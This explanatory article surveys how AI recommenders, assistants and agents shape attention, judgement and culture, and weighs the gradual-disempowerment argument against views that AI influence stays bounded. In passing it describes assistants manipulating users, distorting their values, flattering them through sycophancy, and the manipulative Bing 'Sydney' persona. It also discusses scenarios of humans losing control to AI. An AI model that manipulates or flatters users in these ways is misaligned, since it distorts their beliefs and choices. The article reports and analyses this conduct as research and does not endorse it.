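# How AI systems shape human attention, judgement and cultural values as their capabilities grow

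## How AI systems reach attention, judgement and values

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems select much of what people see online, answer their questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks for them. Each of these activities gives the systems some influence over the people who use them, and researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and media studies study how much. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, the first recommender system, which asked people questions, sorted them into "stereotypes" by their answers and suggested books they might like. Most later recommender systems infer what people want from what they click, watch and buy. Newer AI systems also write, argue, make pictures and take actions on people's behalf.

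### Attention, judgement and cultural values

Attention is the time and focus a person gives to one thing rather than another. Judgement covers forming beliefs, weighing what matters and deciding what to do. Cultural values are a group's shared standards for what counts as good, beautiful, credible or normal.

Personal values differ from shared values and from passing wishes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team from the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, use the word "values" for deeper guiding principles that hold across situations, and "preferences" for wants that apply only in particular instances. Wanting to watch one more video at midnight is a preference, while caring about honesty is a value because it shapes how someone behaves at work, at home and when filing taxes.

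Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest. A conversation with an AI assistant might leave her believing that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might have the facts right, but the conversation might push her, without her noticing, towards the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or her facts and values might both be intact, but because she is short of time she asks an AI to draft a public comment, and it misstates her position.

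An assistant could equally push a supporter of the project into opposing it. Not every change that technology brings is harmful under this definition. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she has not lost touch with reality or with what she cares about. Similarly, following someone else's lead is harmful only if it distorts beliefs, values or actions.

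On an ordinary weekday, a woman hunting for a flat might open a video app on the bus. Software has chosen the order of the clips, and she spends nine minutes watching kitchen renovations she hadn't looked for. At lunch she asks an AI assistant whether a clause in a lease is normal and how to tell her flatmate she is moving out. The answer affects her judgement through both the facts it contains and the view it conveys of what a considerate person would do.

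OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a product announcement of December 2026, gives examples of what its personal agents, called dots, can do: catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, watch several websites for apartments that match a budget and preferences, and spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. Someone using an agent to find an apartment might read three listings instead of forty. By selecting those three, the agent shapes both her attention and her decision before she sees any of the listings.

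In the evening she plays a recommended playlist, makes a poster for the volunteer event with an image generator and asks the assistant for a short speech of thanks. People learn what a poster or a speech should be like from the ones around them, so if AI systems produce a large share of those, the shared standard may change. This applies to public language too. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use assistants to help write speeches.

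### Recommender systems, assistants and agents

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. YouTube, Netflix, Amazon, Meta and X all use them. One long-standing method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree in the future. If two listeners share forty favourite bands, the software offers each of them the bands that only the other has listened to. Content-based filtering compares the items, so someone who listens to slow piano pieces is offered more of them. Most current systems combine the two methods.

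In one common design for social media, a model turns a user's history into a long list of numbers, and another model does the same for each post. The software measures how similar the two lists are and passes the best matches to a ranking model, which orders them. Meta's recommendation model has up to 150 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is comparable to some large language models.

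The usual training target is engagement, meaning measured user behaviour such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. Software that puts the items a user is most likely to click at the top tends to get more clicks, so ranking by predicted behaviour also influences that behaviour. Some engineers treat the whole problem as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Here the user is the environment the software acts on, and a click is the reward. This reward does not distinguish clicks the user is glad of from clicks she regrets unless the engineers add a signal for the difference. Platforms do combine several signals in their ranking formulas, and the mix matters a good deal.

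An assistant is a language model that people consult in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Post-training then sets how it behaves towards users. Sharma and colleagues describe the common approach, in which developers gather human feedback on answers and train a second model, called the preference model, to predict which answers people will rate higher. Developers then use its scores as the reward in further training. When the preference model scores one answer much higher than another, it predicts that most people would pick the first.

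Training therefore aims for answers that people would approve of, which only partly overlap with true or useful answers. Most preference data record what raters like in the short term, and training on such data can encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Since the first chatbots, developers have changed their training methods and now often add synthetic examples generated from written specifications or "constitutions" for the model's behaviour, though human feedback remains central.

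An agent completes tasks by acting. *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*, NDTV's report on OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, gives the examples of managing calendars, booking reservations and sorting email. An agent usually uses the same sort of language model as an assistant, with access to a browser, files and accounts. Developers can train it by setting tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The training then aims for a result, such as a reserved table or a refund under way, rather than an answer that someone likes.

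OpenAI's dots are an example of how much AI agents can now do in consumer products. Unlike a regular chatbot, a dot is always on, acts without a prompt, and uses its own computer in the cloud to browse websites, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). With permission, it can sign in to the user's accounts. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that a dot also draws on earlier conversations to remember preferences and can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. An activity view lets the user follow its tasks and stop them.

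These categories describe functions, and one product can perform all of them. ChatGPT can now find plug-ins for users mid-conversation, which reminded a live-blogger in Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) of sponsored sites on Google. When ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that use of its search function had nearly tripled in a year and that an advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. A company that earns money when its assistant sends people to other businesses has some of the same incentives as a company that runs a feed. Post-training for helpful answers does not remove those incentives, though it may well restrain how the company acts on them.

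### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest term. It covers any effect on what a person attends to, believes, wants or does. If a feed places a video about the forest project at the top of the resident's screen and she thinks about the project all week, the feed has influenced her without presenting an argument.

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude or actions through communication. If an assistant tells an undecided woman which species live in a forest and how many jobs a project there would bring, and she comes to oppose the project, it has persuaded her. Researchers report these effects in percentage points relative to a control group. If 46% of people who saw an argument oppose the project, compared with 40% of those who didn't see it, the effect is six points.

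Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning rather than addressing it. If an assistant invents a one-hour deadline so that a user signs a petition before she can think, it has manipulated her, even if the petition deserved her signature. The line between manipulation and persuasion is sometimes blurry. A true and vivid story about one displaced owl, for example, both informs her and works on her feelings. An argument that addresses her reasoning can still mislead her if its facts are wrong, so avoiding manipulation does not guarantee that her judgement improves.

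Much of the worry about AI's influence on attention, judgement and values concerns autonomy, a term used for both humans and machines. Personal autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Human agency is the capacity of people, individually or together, to make choices that affect what happens. Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval.

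A person can have agency or autonomy without the other. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone can act effectively on values she holds only because of coercion or manipulation, in which case she has agency but lacks autonomy. A tenant who knows exactly what she thinks of a rent rise but can do nothing about it is in the opposite position. Machine autonomy need not reduce either. An AI agent that searches for flats overnight may widen a person's choices if it searches for what she wants.

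Machine autonomy also varies from step to step within a single task. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy, both without being asked. It starts the refund claim only once the user approves. The user also confirms every payment, Mediasat reports. These approval points leave a decision with the user, but the company chose where to put them and could move them.

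### What "more capable" means

Here, a more capable system is one that can work through longer tasks, make better arguments, produce more and better media, and do more of the work people are willing to delegate. These abilities don't necessarily improve together, and they affect different things. Better arguments might make a system more persuasive. When video is cheap to make, feeds have more to rank and creators have more to compete with.

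As AI agents take on longer tasks, they work for longer without anyone checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work in July, an agent that can work on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps and completing them independently. Someone who receives a finished report from it can judge the conclusions, but she will find it harder to judge the dozens of small choices about sources and emphasis that produced them. She didn't see the agent make those choices, and checking them all would use up the time she had hoped to save.

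Self-improving AI is AI that does a substantial part of the research that produces more capable AI. Systems that write most of the code and run most of the experiments for their successors would qualify, even if people supervised them. Such systems could shorten the time that people and institutions have to adapt to each new level of capability.

### The scale of use

OpenAI said at the September 2026 conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the figure on stage, according to Engadget. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), collects the company's earlier disclosures, which show how the number grew.

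| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The count doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then grew by half over roughly the next year, a smaller proportional increase but about the same number of added users. Competitors are large too. TVN24's Polish report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives Google's Gemini app a billion monthly users and Meta AI more than a billion in autumn 2025, but notes that monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones.

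All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. They measure how many people use the assistants, so a weekly user may have asked for one recipe or talked to the assistant for hours every day. Far fewer people use agents so far. OpenAI offers dots only on paid plans, and it had a little over 100 million paying customers in December 2026, so at most about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users could have had one. Users of recommender systems are harder to count, partly because few people decide to use one. Anybody who opens a social media app, a streaming service or a large online shop is likely to use one, whether or not they think of it as AI.

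### The question and three answers to it

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems' influence will keep growing as they become more capable, up to systems that help build their successors, and about how it will affect attention, judgement and culture. Some expect the influence to grow until people no longer control society's direction, because AI will gradually replace the human participation that keeps the economy, culture and the state responsive to human wishes. Others expect it to stay bounded, because people resist persuasion, institutions change slowly and each gain in capability may add less influence than the last. Still others think that design and incentives decide the outcome, so equally capable systems could strengthen or weaken people's judgement, depending on what their developers reward and who pays those developers.

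## The view that AI influence grows until people no longer steer

People who think AI's influence will grow until humans no longer steer society expect people and firms to hand one job after another to AI, usually for sensible reasons. They think this could happen without a machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which first circulated in January 2025 and became a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They apply the argument to the economy, the state and culture, and think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

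Jan Kulveit gives a shorter version of the argument in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do mainly because people have been useful to them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI can do the thinking instead, Kulveit expects all these systems to serve people less well.

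### The argument step by step

The argument starts from a forecast that AI systems will become better and cheaper than people at making and selecting culture and at giving advice. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that develops the cultural part of the argument, cites some evidence on quality. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, readers could not tell AI-written poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Poems are short, though, so the result is weak evidence about novels or films.

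Competition then rewards whoever adopts the systems, so people could lose authority without anyone wanting to give it up. A publisher that pays illustrators has higher costs than one that generates its pictures, so it has to charge more, earn less or switch. The same could happen in management. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms replacing human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage. AI-run operations then move too fast for people to follow, which gives everyone else a reason to adopt more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control.

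Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work expresses values that people working without AI would not have expressed.

The next premise is that culture has served people partly because it needs living, functioning people to carry it. Researchers who study cultural evolution treat beliefs, songs and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, a variant that badly harmed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. For example, a movement that persuaded its followers to stop eating or working would not last long. Sahoo calls this a weak but real guardrail. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, argue that intelligent machines now alter how variants arise, how people pass them on and which ones survive.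 AI systems that produce and pass on culture could remove the guardrail, because culture would no longer need people to carry it.

Finally, the argument requires that nothing else would keep culture and institutions answerable to people. When Kulveit says that automation may take away humans' economic power, people often answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says the state may care less about citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs, they answer that democratic culture will hold it in check. If he says culture may drift too, they suggest that the economy or the government might fix that. He thinks each answer is reasonable on its own, but he doubts that any of these systems could correct the others, because all of them would be losing their reliance on humans at the same time.

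### Two extreme outcomes for culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe two extreme outcomes for culture. In one, people can no longer follow it. AI systems write for and answer one another, and build on the results, until a person who encounters this work cannot tell what it means or whether to object to it. She could ask an AI for a summary, but would then depend on its judgement about what mattered. People would still have their own songs and jokes, but the culture that influences laws and markets would develop among AI systems.

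The other outcome involves superstimuli, a biologists' term for artificial objects that provoke a stronger response than the natural thing an animal evolved to respond to. Some birds, for example, will try to sit on an oversized fake egg instead of their own. A cultural superstimulus would be a story, companion or video so well fitted to human weaknesses that people kept choosing it against their own judgement. That would count as manipulation, since a person could understand every word and still be unable to stop.

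In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson is less worried about either outcome. He sees nothing wrong with a great deal of culture being beyond human reach, and would not limit it for that reason. On superstimuli, he agrees that apps such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses. But he expects the people they exploit to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who choose culture that helps them flourish. This correction takes time, because people have to notice the harm and agree on its cause, so it may come too late if new superstimuli appear faster than that.

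### AI as producer, selector and conversation partner

Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean that AI gradually displaces people from making, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, without people recognising it. He describes three mechanisms.

AI produces stories, images and music that are cheaper than human work and better fitted to each person, so human artists reach fewer people and find it harder to earn a living. AI also selects which ideas and styles reach whom. People still watch and read, but they have less influence over what spreads.

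Sahoo considers AI's role as a conversation partner the most profound of the three. People work out what they value partly by talking to friends, teachers and opponents. When someone asks an assistant rather than her sister how to break bad news to a flatmate, she may get good advice, but her sister has no part in deciding what counts as considerate. One such conversation hardly matters, but if companions, therapists, mentors and debating partners are mostly AI, Sahoo argues, human experience no longer anchors how values develop.

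Sahoo expects speed, bias and feedback to make these effects worse, because AI produces cultural variants faster than societies can learn to resist the harmful ones, it favours the groups that dominate its training data, and its output enters the training data of later models. His example of feedback is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their accounts probably became training data, and researchers later found that they could prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, rather than humans, spread the persona. The example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because people publicised Sydney and wrote the later prompts.

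*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI can reduce variety in what people learn from each other and create, which could slow cumulative cultural evolution. This is in some tension with the claim that AI speeds up cultural change, though both could be true if AI produces far more items but fewer new kinds of item. Less variety would also weaken the safeguard that competition between groups provides, since this competition eliminates harmful customs only when the groups differ.

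Sahoo also claims that the wider loss of influence begins with culture. People use the values they get from culture to decide how to vote and what to buy. If those values drift, he expects politics to drift with them, and then economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI. He adds that people notice when they lose a job or their votes stop mattering, but a change in culture can feel like a change in what they want.

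As evidence, he claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The two works he cites for this date from 2014, before most of the period he describes, and a separate body of experiments has studied how ranked feeds affect opinion.

### Whether people ever controlled culture

In his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody chose which slang would survive the last century, and many customs have spread that few people would have voted for.

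Cowen is right about control, but the argument depends on a weaker claim, that culture had to keep enough people alive and productive to survive. Davidson rejects much of the rest of the argument, but he agrees that the need for human labour has kept cultural evolution within limits and that removing those limits is a real cause for concern.

Cowen also sees no reason to think that a critical mass of AIs would collude against humans. He thinks Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to cooperate much, and that with cheap copies of leading models available, many people will probably own capable systems and check one another. But the argument doesn't depend on collusion. The publisher who drops her illustrators is not conspiring with anyone, and competition between American and Chinese AI could make both countries hand over more decisions.

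His point about ownership is harder to dismiss. If most people had a capable system that served them faithfully, they could use it to resist much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kulveit doubts this will happen, because powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems. A lot of power would have to shift to individuals before a person could have an assistant that runs in her garage and represents her faithfully.

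### Whether people who pay for culture control it

AI may come to produce most culture, but Davidson argues that humans will still account for most of the demand as long as they have most of the money. He expects them to keep it, because people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Culture that was bad for its audience would then lose paying customers.

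People might also continue to want human-made work because a human made it. Readers who can't tell an AI poem from a human one may still care who wrote it, much as people pay more for an original painting than for an indistinguishable copy. That preference would support a market for human art even after AI became better by every other measure, if buyers could trust the labels that identify human work.

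Defenders of the gradual argument reply that this treats tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Someone who grows up surrounded by AI music may not care who made it. Defenders also point out that influence doesn't always depend on wealth. For instance, anonymous accounts run by people of modest means in India and Pakistan influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, including among some very rich readers.

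Critics can also answer that humans would presumably own the AI systems that produced the culture. But knowing who owns a system shows who profits from it, and much less about what it produces. People own today's clickbait sites, yet competition for clicks still decides much of what those sites publish. Human owners would also have the incentive to change users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

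The demand argument is therefore strongest for people who have money and settled tastes. It is weaker for children, whose tastes are still forming, and for anyone who depends on wages and owns no capital.

### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the story are really examples of other risks. Either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users don't want, or a small group of humans ends up with the power. He asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if alignment succeeds. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite successful alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration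 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He reached that figure after a couple of days' thought, so it is little more than a ranking of the risks.

Kulveit answers by asking whom the AI is aligned to. A ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, whose interests can differ from those of the minister and the public. By the time superintelligent systems arrive, weaker ones will already have spread through the institutions that build them and changed what those institutions reward. Defenders of the view compare the people nominally in charge to the British monarch. The tax authority still collects customs duties in the King's name, but he has almost no say over the rates or how the government spends the money.

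The history of the monarchy also supports the critics, because kings lost power partly through open conflict. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after fighting Parliament for power. People with power may well notice that they are losing it and resist.

Davidson then tries to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. Users prefer AIs that flatter them and their political side. Companies gradually stop offering truthful ones, partly because truthful systems would make them look bad, and eventually nobody has an adviser who will warn them. He found this more convincing than he expected, but he still doubts that the incentives against truth would be strong enough to suppress all warnings.

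Davidson considers it more likely that a small number of owners and officials will stay in control while everyone else loses influence. That contradicts the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but ordinary citizens would be little better off.

### Resistance and rules that keep people involved

Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, economic losses weaken politics and culture, which leads to further economic losses, while people mostly stand by. He thinks large technological changes usually provoke organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on the use of AI in film and television. The people AI threatens today are often highly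 skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while China's government has much tighter control over companies and public debate. He expects these places to take different paths, and some could reverse course.

His examples make passive acceptance implausible, but they don't show that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces that a revolt would have to overcome. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

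Rules could preserve a role for people even where the market would not, for example by keeping human artists in work long after software became cheaper. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies with binding authority over cultural uses of AI, payments from AI companies to human creators, and approval before companies release new kinds of cultural AI. He accepts that countries with strict rules would be at a competitive disadvantage, since AI-made content crosses borders easily, so he also wants an international body to coordinate countries' rules. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he is gloomier and knows of no good proposed solution.

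Much depends on whether people would recognise the problem in time. Davidson thinks the slow pace helps, because people could study the effects as they emerged and use AI to respond. Sahoo expects people not to feel the loss at all, so he wants rules in place beforehand. He could take people's contentment as a sign of capture, which makes his claim hard to test by asking them, and a useful test would need evidence that doesn't depend on how they feel about the change.

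### What the view predicts

Sahoo's proposed Cultural Human Influence Index would provide some of that evidence. It is a weighted average of four measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where lower scores mean less human influence or less variety.

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI-made work's share of the time people spend on culture, with each field weighted by its importance to the community |
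| Selection | Share of curation decisions under meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach |
| Participation | Social time with other people, divided by social time with people and AI combined |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture divided by variety of the human-made baseline, capped at 1 |

If people in a country spent three hours with one another for every hour with an AI companion, the participation score would be 0.75. If the view is right, scores like this will fall over the next few years, and fall faster where AI is cheaper and less regulated. Sahoo proposes that regulators investigate any measure that drops by more than a set amount within twelve months. Nobody has yet calculated the index for a real country, and it has problems. Large social media feeds would probably score near zero on selection already, because no person reviews most of their rankings. The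 diversity score could also stay high while culture narrowed, if human-made work became more uniform along with AI-made work.

A falling score would show that AI was doing more of the cultural work, but a community might choose that freely, as Sahoo admits. To support the rest of the argument, researchers would also need to find that institutions become less responsive to people as they need them less. They could look at public finances, for example. If a government draws a shrinking share of its revenue from wages, the argument implies that it will gradually become less responsive to what workers want than similar governments that still depend on them.

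Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the spread of ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable, because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's risks. Growing support for these ideologies among voters, or among the people who build and regulate AI, would be evidence for the prediction, especially if it followed the adoption of AI rather than preceding it. A few enthusiasts would be weak evidence, because almost any idea has some.

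If Jedlička is right, there will be more strikes, new political movements and growing differences between countries. Some of that could also happen under gradual disempowerment, since people can resist and lose. Industries where workers win rules that keep humans involved will be a better test. If those industries still have human writers, editors or managers a decade later, and haven't lost their audiences to cheaper AI-run competitors, competition is weaker than the argument for gradual disempowerment requires.

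## The view that AI influence stays bounded

People who expect AI's influence to stay bounded can accept that AI systems will become much more capable. They think influence depends mainly on what listeners already believe, how much time listeners give a message, who argues the other side and how quickly institutions change. A better model doesn't automatically change any of those. The case draws on cognitive science, political science and the history of technology, and one part could be wrong even if the others are right.

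### People check what they hear

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than scholars have often assumed. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the psychological evidence and concludes that people compare a message with what they already believe and trust it more when its source seems competent and well-meaning. His book *Not Born Yesterday*, summarised in *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, gives an evolutionary reason. Mercier argues that language could not have evolved if dishonest speakers could easily exploit listeners, so it must have developed together with ways of deciding whom to believe.

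Mercier calls these mechanisms "open vigilance" because they let people accept most useful messages and reject most harmful ones. New York Journal of Books' review of *Not Born Yesterday* describes two of them, checking whether a claim is plausible and reasoning about the argument for it. A resident who has walked in a forest for years will probably not believe an assistant that describes it as degraded scrub, but she might change her mind if the assistant gave her a good argument.

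Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than is often thought but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Vigilance is also harder with an AI assistant. Someone who has had a year of good answers about recipes and leases has reason to think her assistant competent, and its manner suggests that it means well. She also tends to ask it about things she doesn't know, so she has few beliefs to check the answer against. Vigilance should therefore protect her better against a blatant falsehood than against a slight slant in an otherwise reliable answer.

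### Why campaigns change few votes

In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied American voters and helped found the limited-effects tradition, whose members thought campaigns mostly had minimal effects on how people voted. Many later reviewers rejected that conclusion, but Kalla and Broockman (2017) revived a strong version of it in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*.

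"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. The experiments compared voters contacted by a campaign, for example by post, by phone or at the door, with similar voters it had not contacted. For the new experiments, the researchers worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Its canvassers asked people which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. This let the researchers rule out that voters had never received the message. The average effect on candidate choice was still zero.

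Their analysis of the earlier experiments shows where persuasion does seem to work:

| Type of election and contact | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
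| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row amounts to about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading is one in 175. Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of this. In a general election, most voters can already tell from the label which candidate they will prefer, and by the last weeks they have picked up from the news any arguments they are likely to remember. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label. The estimate for primaries is very imprecise, but the one for ballot measures is fairly solid.

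That exception matters for AI, because most questions people ask an assistant have no party label either. Averages can also hide groups that are easier to persuade. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early experiments to find such groups. In one state, this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, and the experiments don't find persuadable groups in every election. But AI could make the conversations much cheaper.

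### Reach can matter more than skill

A better argument makes little difference if few people listen to it. Suppose a city has a million residents. One persuader reaches 1% of them and persuades 10% of her listeners, so she speaks to 10,000 people and changes 1,000 minds. Another reaches half the city and persuades only 1% of his listeners, but changes 5,000 minds. The first would have to persuade half of her listeners to match him.

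This argument makes laboratory results less alarming. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The debaters moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. But the participants had joined a study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most voters would spend with a campaign's chatbot.

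The AI systems also wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human speed and message length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on people being willing to read a lot.

An assistant that people use every day weakens the exposure argument because people come to it with questions and want to read the answers. If a tenth of ChatGPT's billion-plus weekly users asked it about the same public question and its answers changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be more than a million people. The example of the imaginary city assumed that skill and reach came separately, but an assistant can have both. If one reached half the city's residents and persuaded 10% of them, it would change 50,000 minds, ten times as many as the persuader with the wide reach.

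Even so, many of those users only want help with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The exposure argument still applies to assistants, but researchers need to measure exposure by counting conversations about a subject rather than accounts.

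### Rival persuaders

If one campaign uses AI to argue for a new railway, its opponents can use AI to argue against it. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which hearing both sides of a debate limits, and often eliminates, the effect of either side's framing, so two sides could spend heavily on persuasion and leave opinion roughly where it was. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar contest in legal services and scientific research, where competitors use AI's productivity gains against one another and society benefits little.

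In the general-election experiments, though, contact seems to have had almost no effect in the first place, and the near-zero result is not itself evidence of cancelling. Voters were chosen for contact at random, so opponents could not have aimed their replies only at those contacted.

For rivals' influence to cancel out, they also need comparable tools. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was small and may have been due to chance.

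Even equally equipped rivals may never reach the same person. When someone privately asks an assistant whether to support the railway, no opponent is there to correct the answer. Rivals' influence also cancels out only where they push in opposite directions. If both campaigns use AI to make people angry, voters could end up angrier even if the result of the vote stays the same.

### Institutions adopt technology slowly

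Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, compared AI with electricity in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to have profound effects, but only after a long series of steps. Developers must turn a model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations must change their procedures and sometimes the law. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to control what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, so a breakthrough in capability is not evidence against their view.

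In medicine, for example, about 12% of American doctors surveyed reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing the decision itself to AI. Prospect adds that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which Narayanan and Kapoor have studied, often fail in real use. Some institutions barely change even when the drawbacks are obvious. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-20th century.

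Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to self-improving AI. They argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for hospitals than for individuals. A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it changes how it makes diagnoses, while a lonely teenager needs only a phone to start using a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new chatbot features now reach users immediately, and that AI companions and the harmful effects of sycophancy surprised most observers. They also point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers can cause harm without waiting for an organisation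 to adopt anything, which is presumably also true of propagandists.

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people keep control, because the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Yet they admit that the United States government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires.

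Critics also question how much can be learned from the present about AI's later effects. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with people who expect superintelligence soon, describe AI as mostly a normal tool until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrives. Both sides expect slow adoption today, so observing it does little to settle which of them is right about later systems.

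### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), a history of such alarms, opens with this case. Parents had watched radio spread through American homes, from 6,000 sets in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

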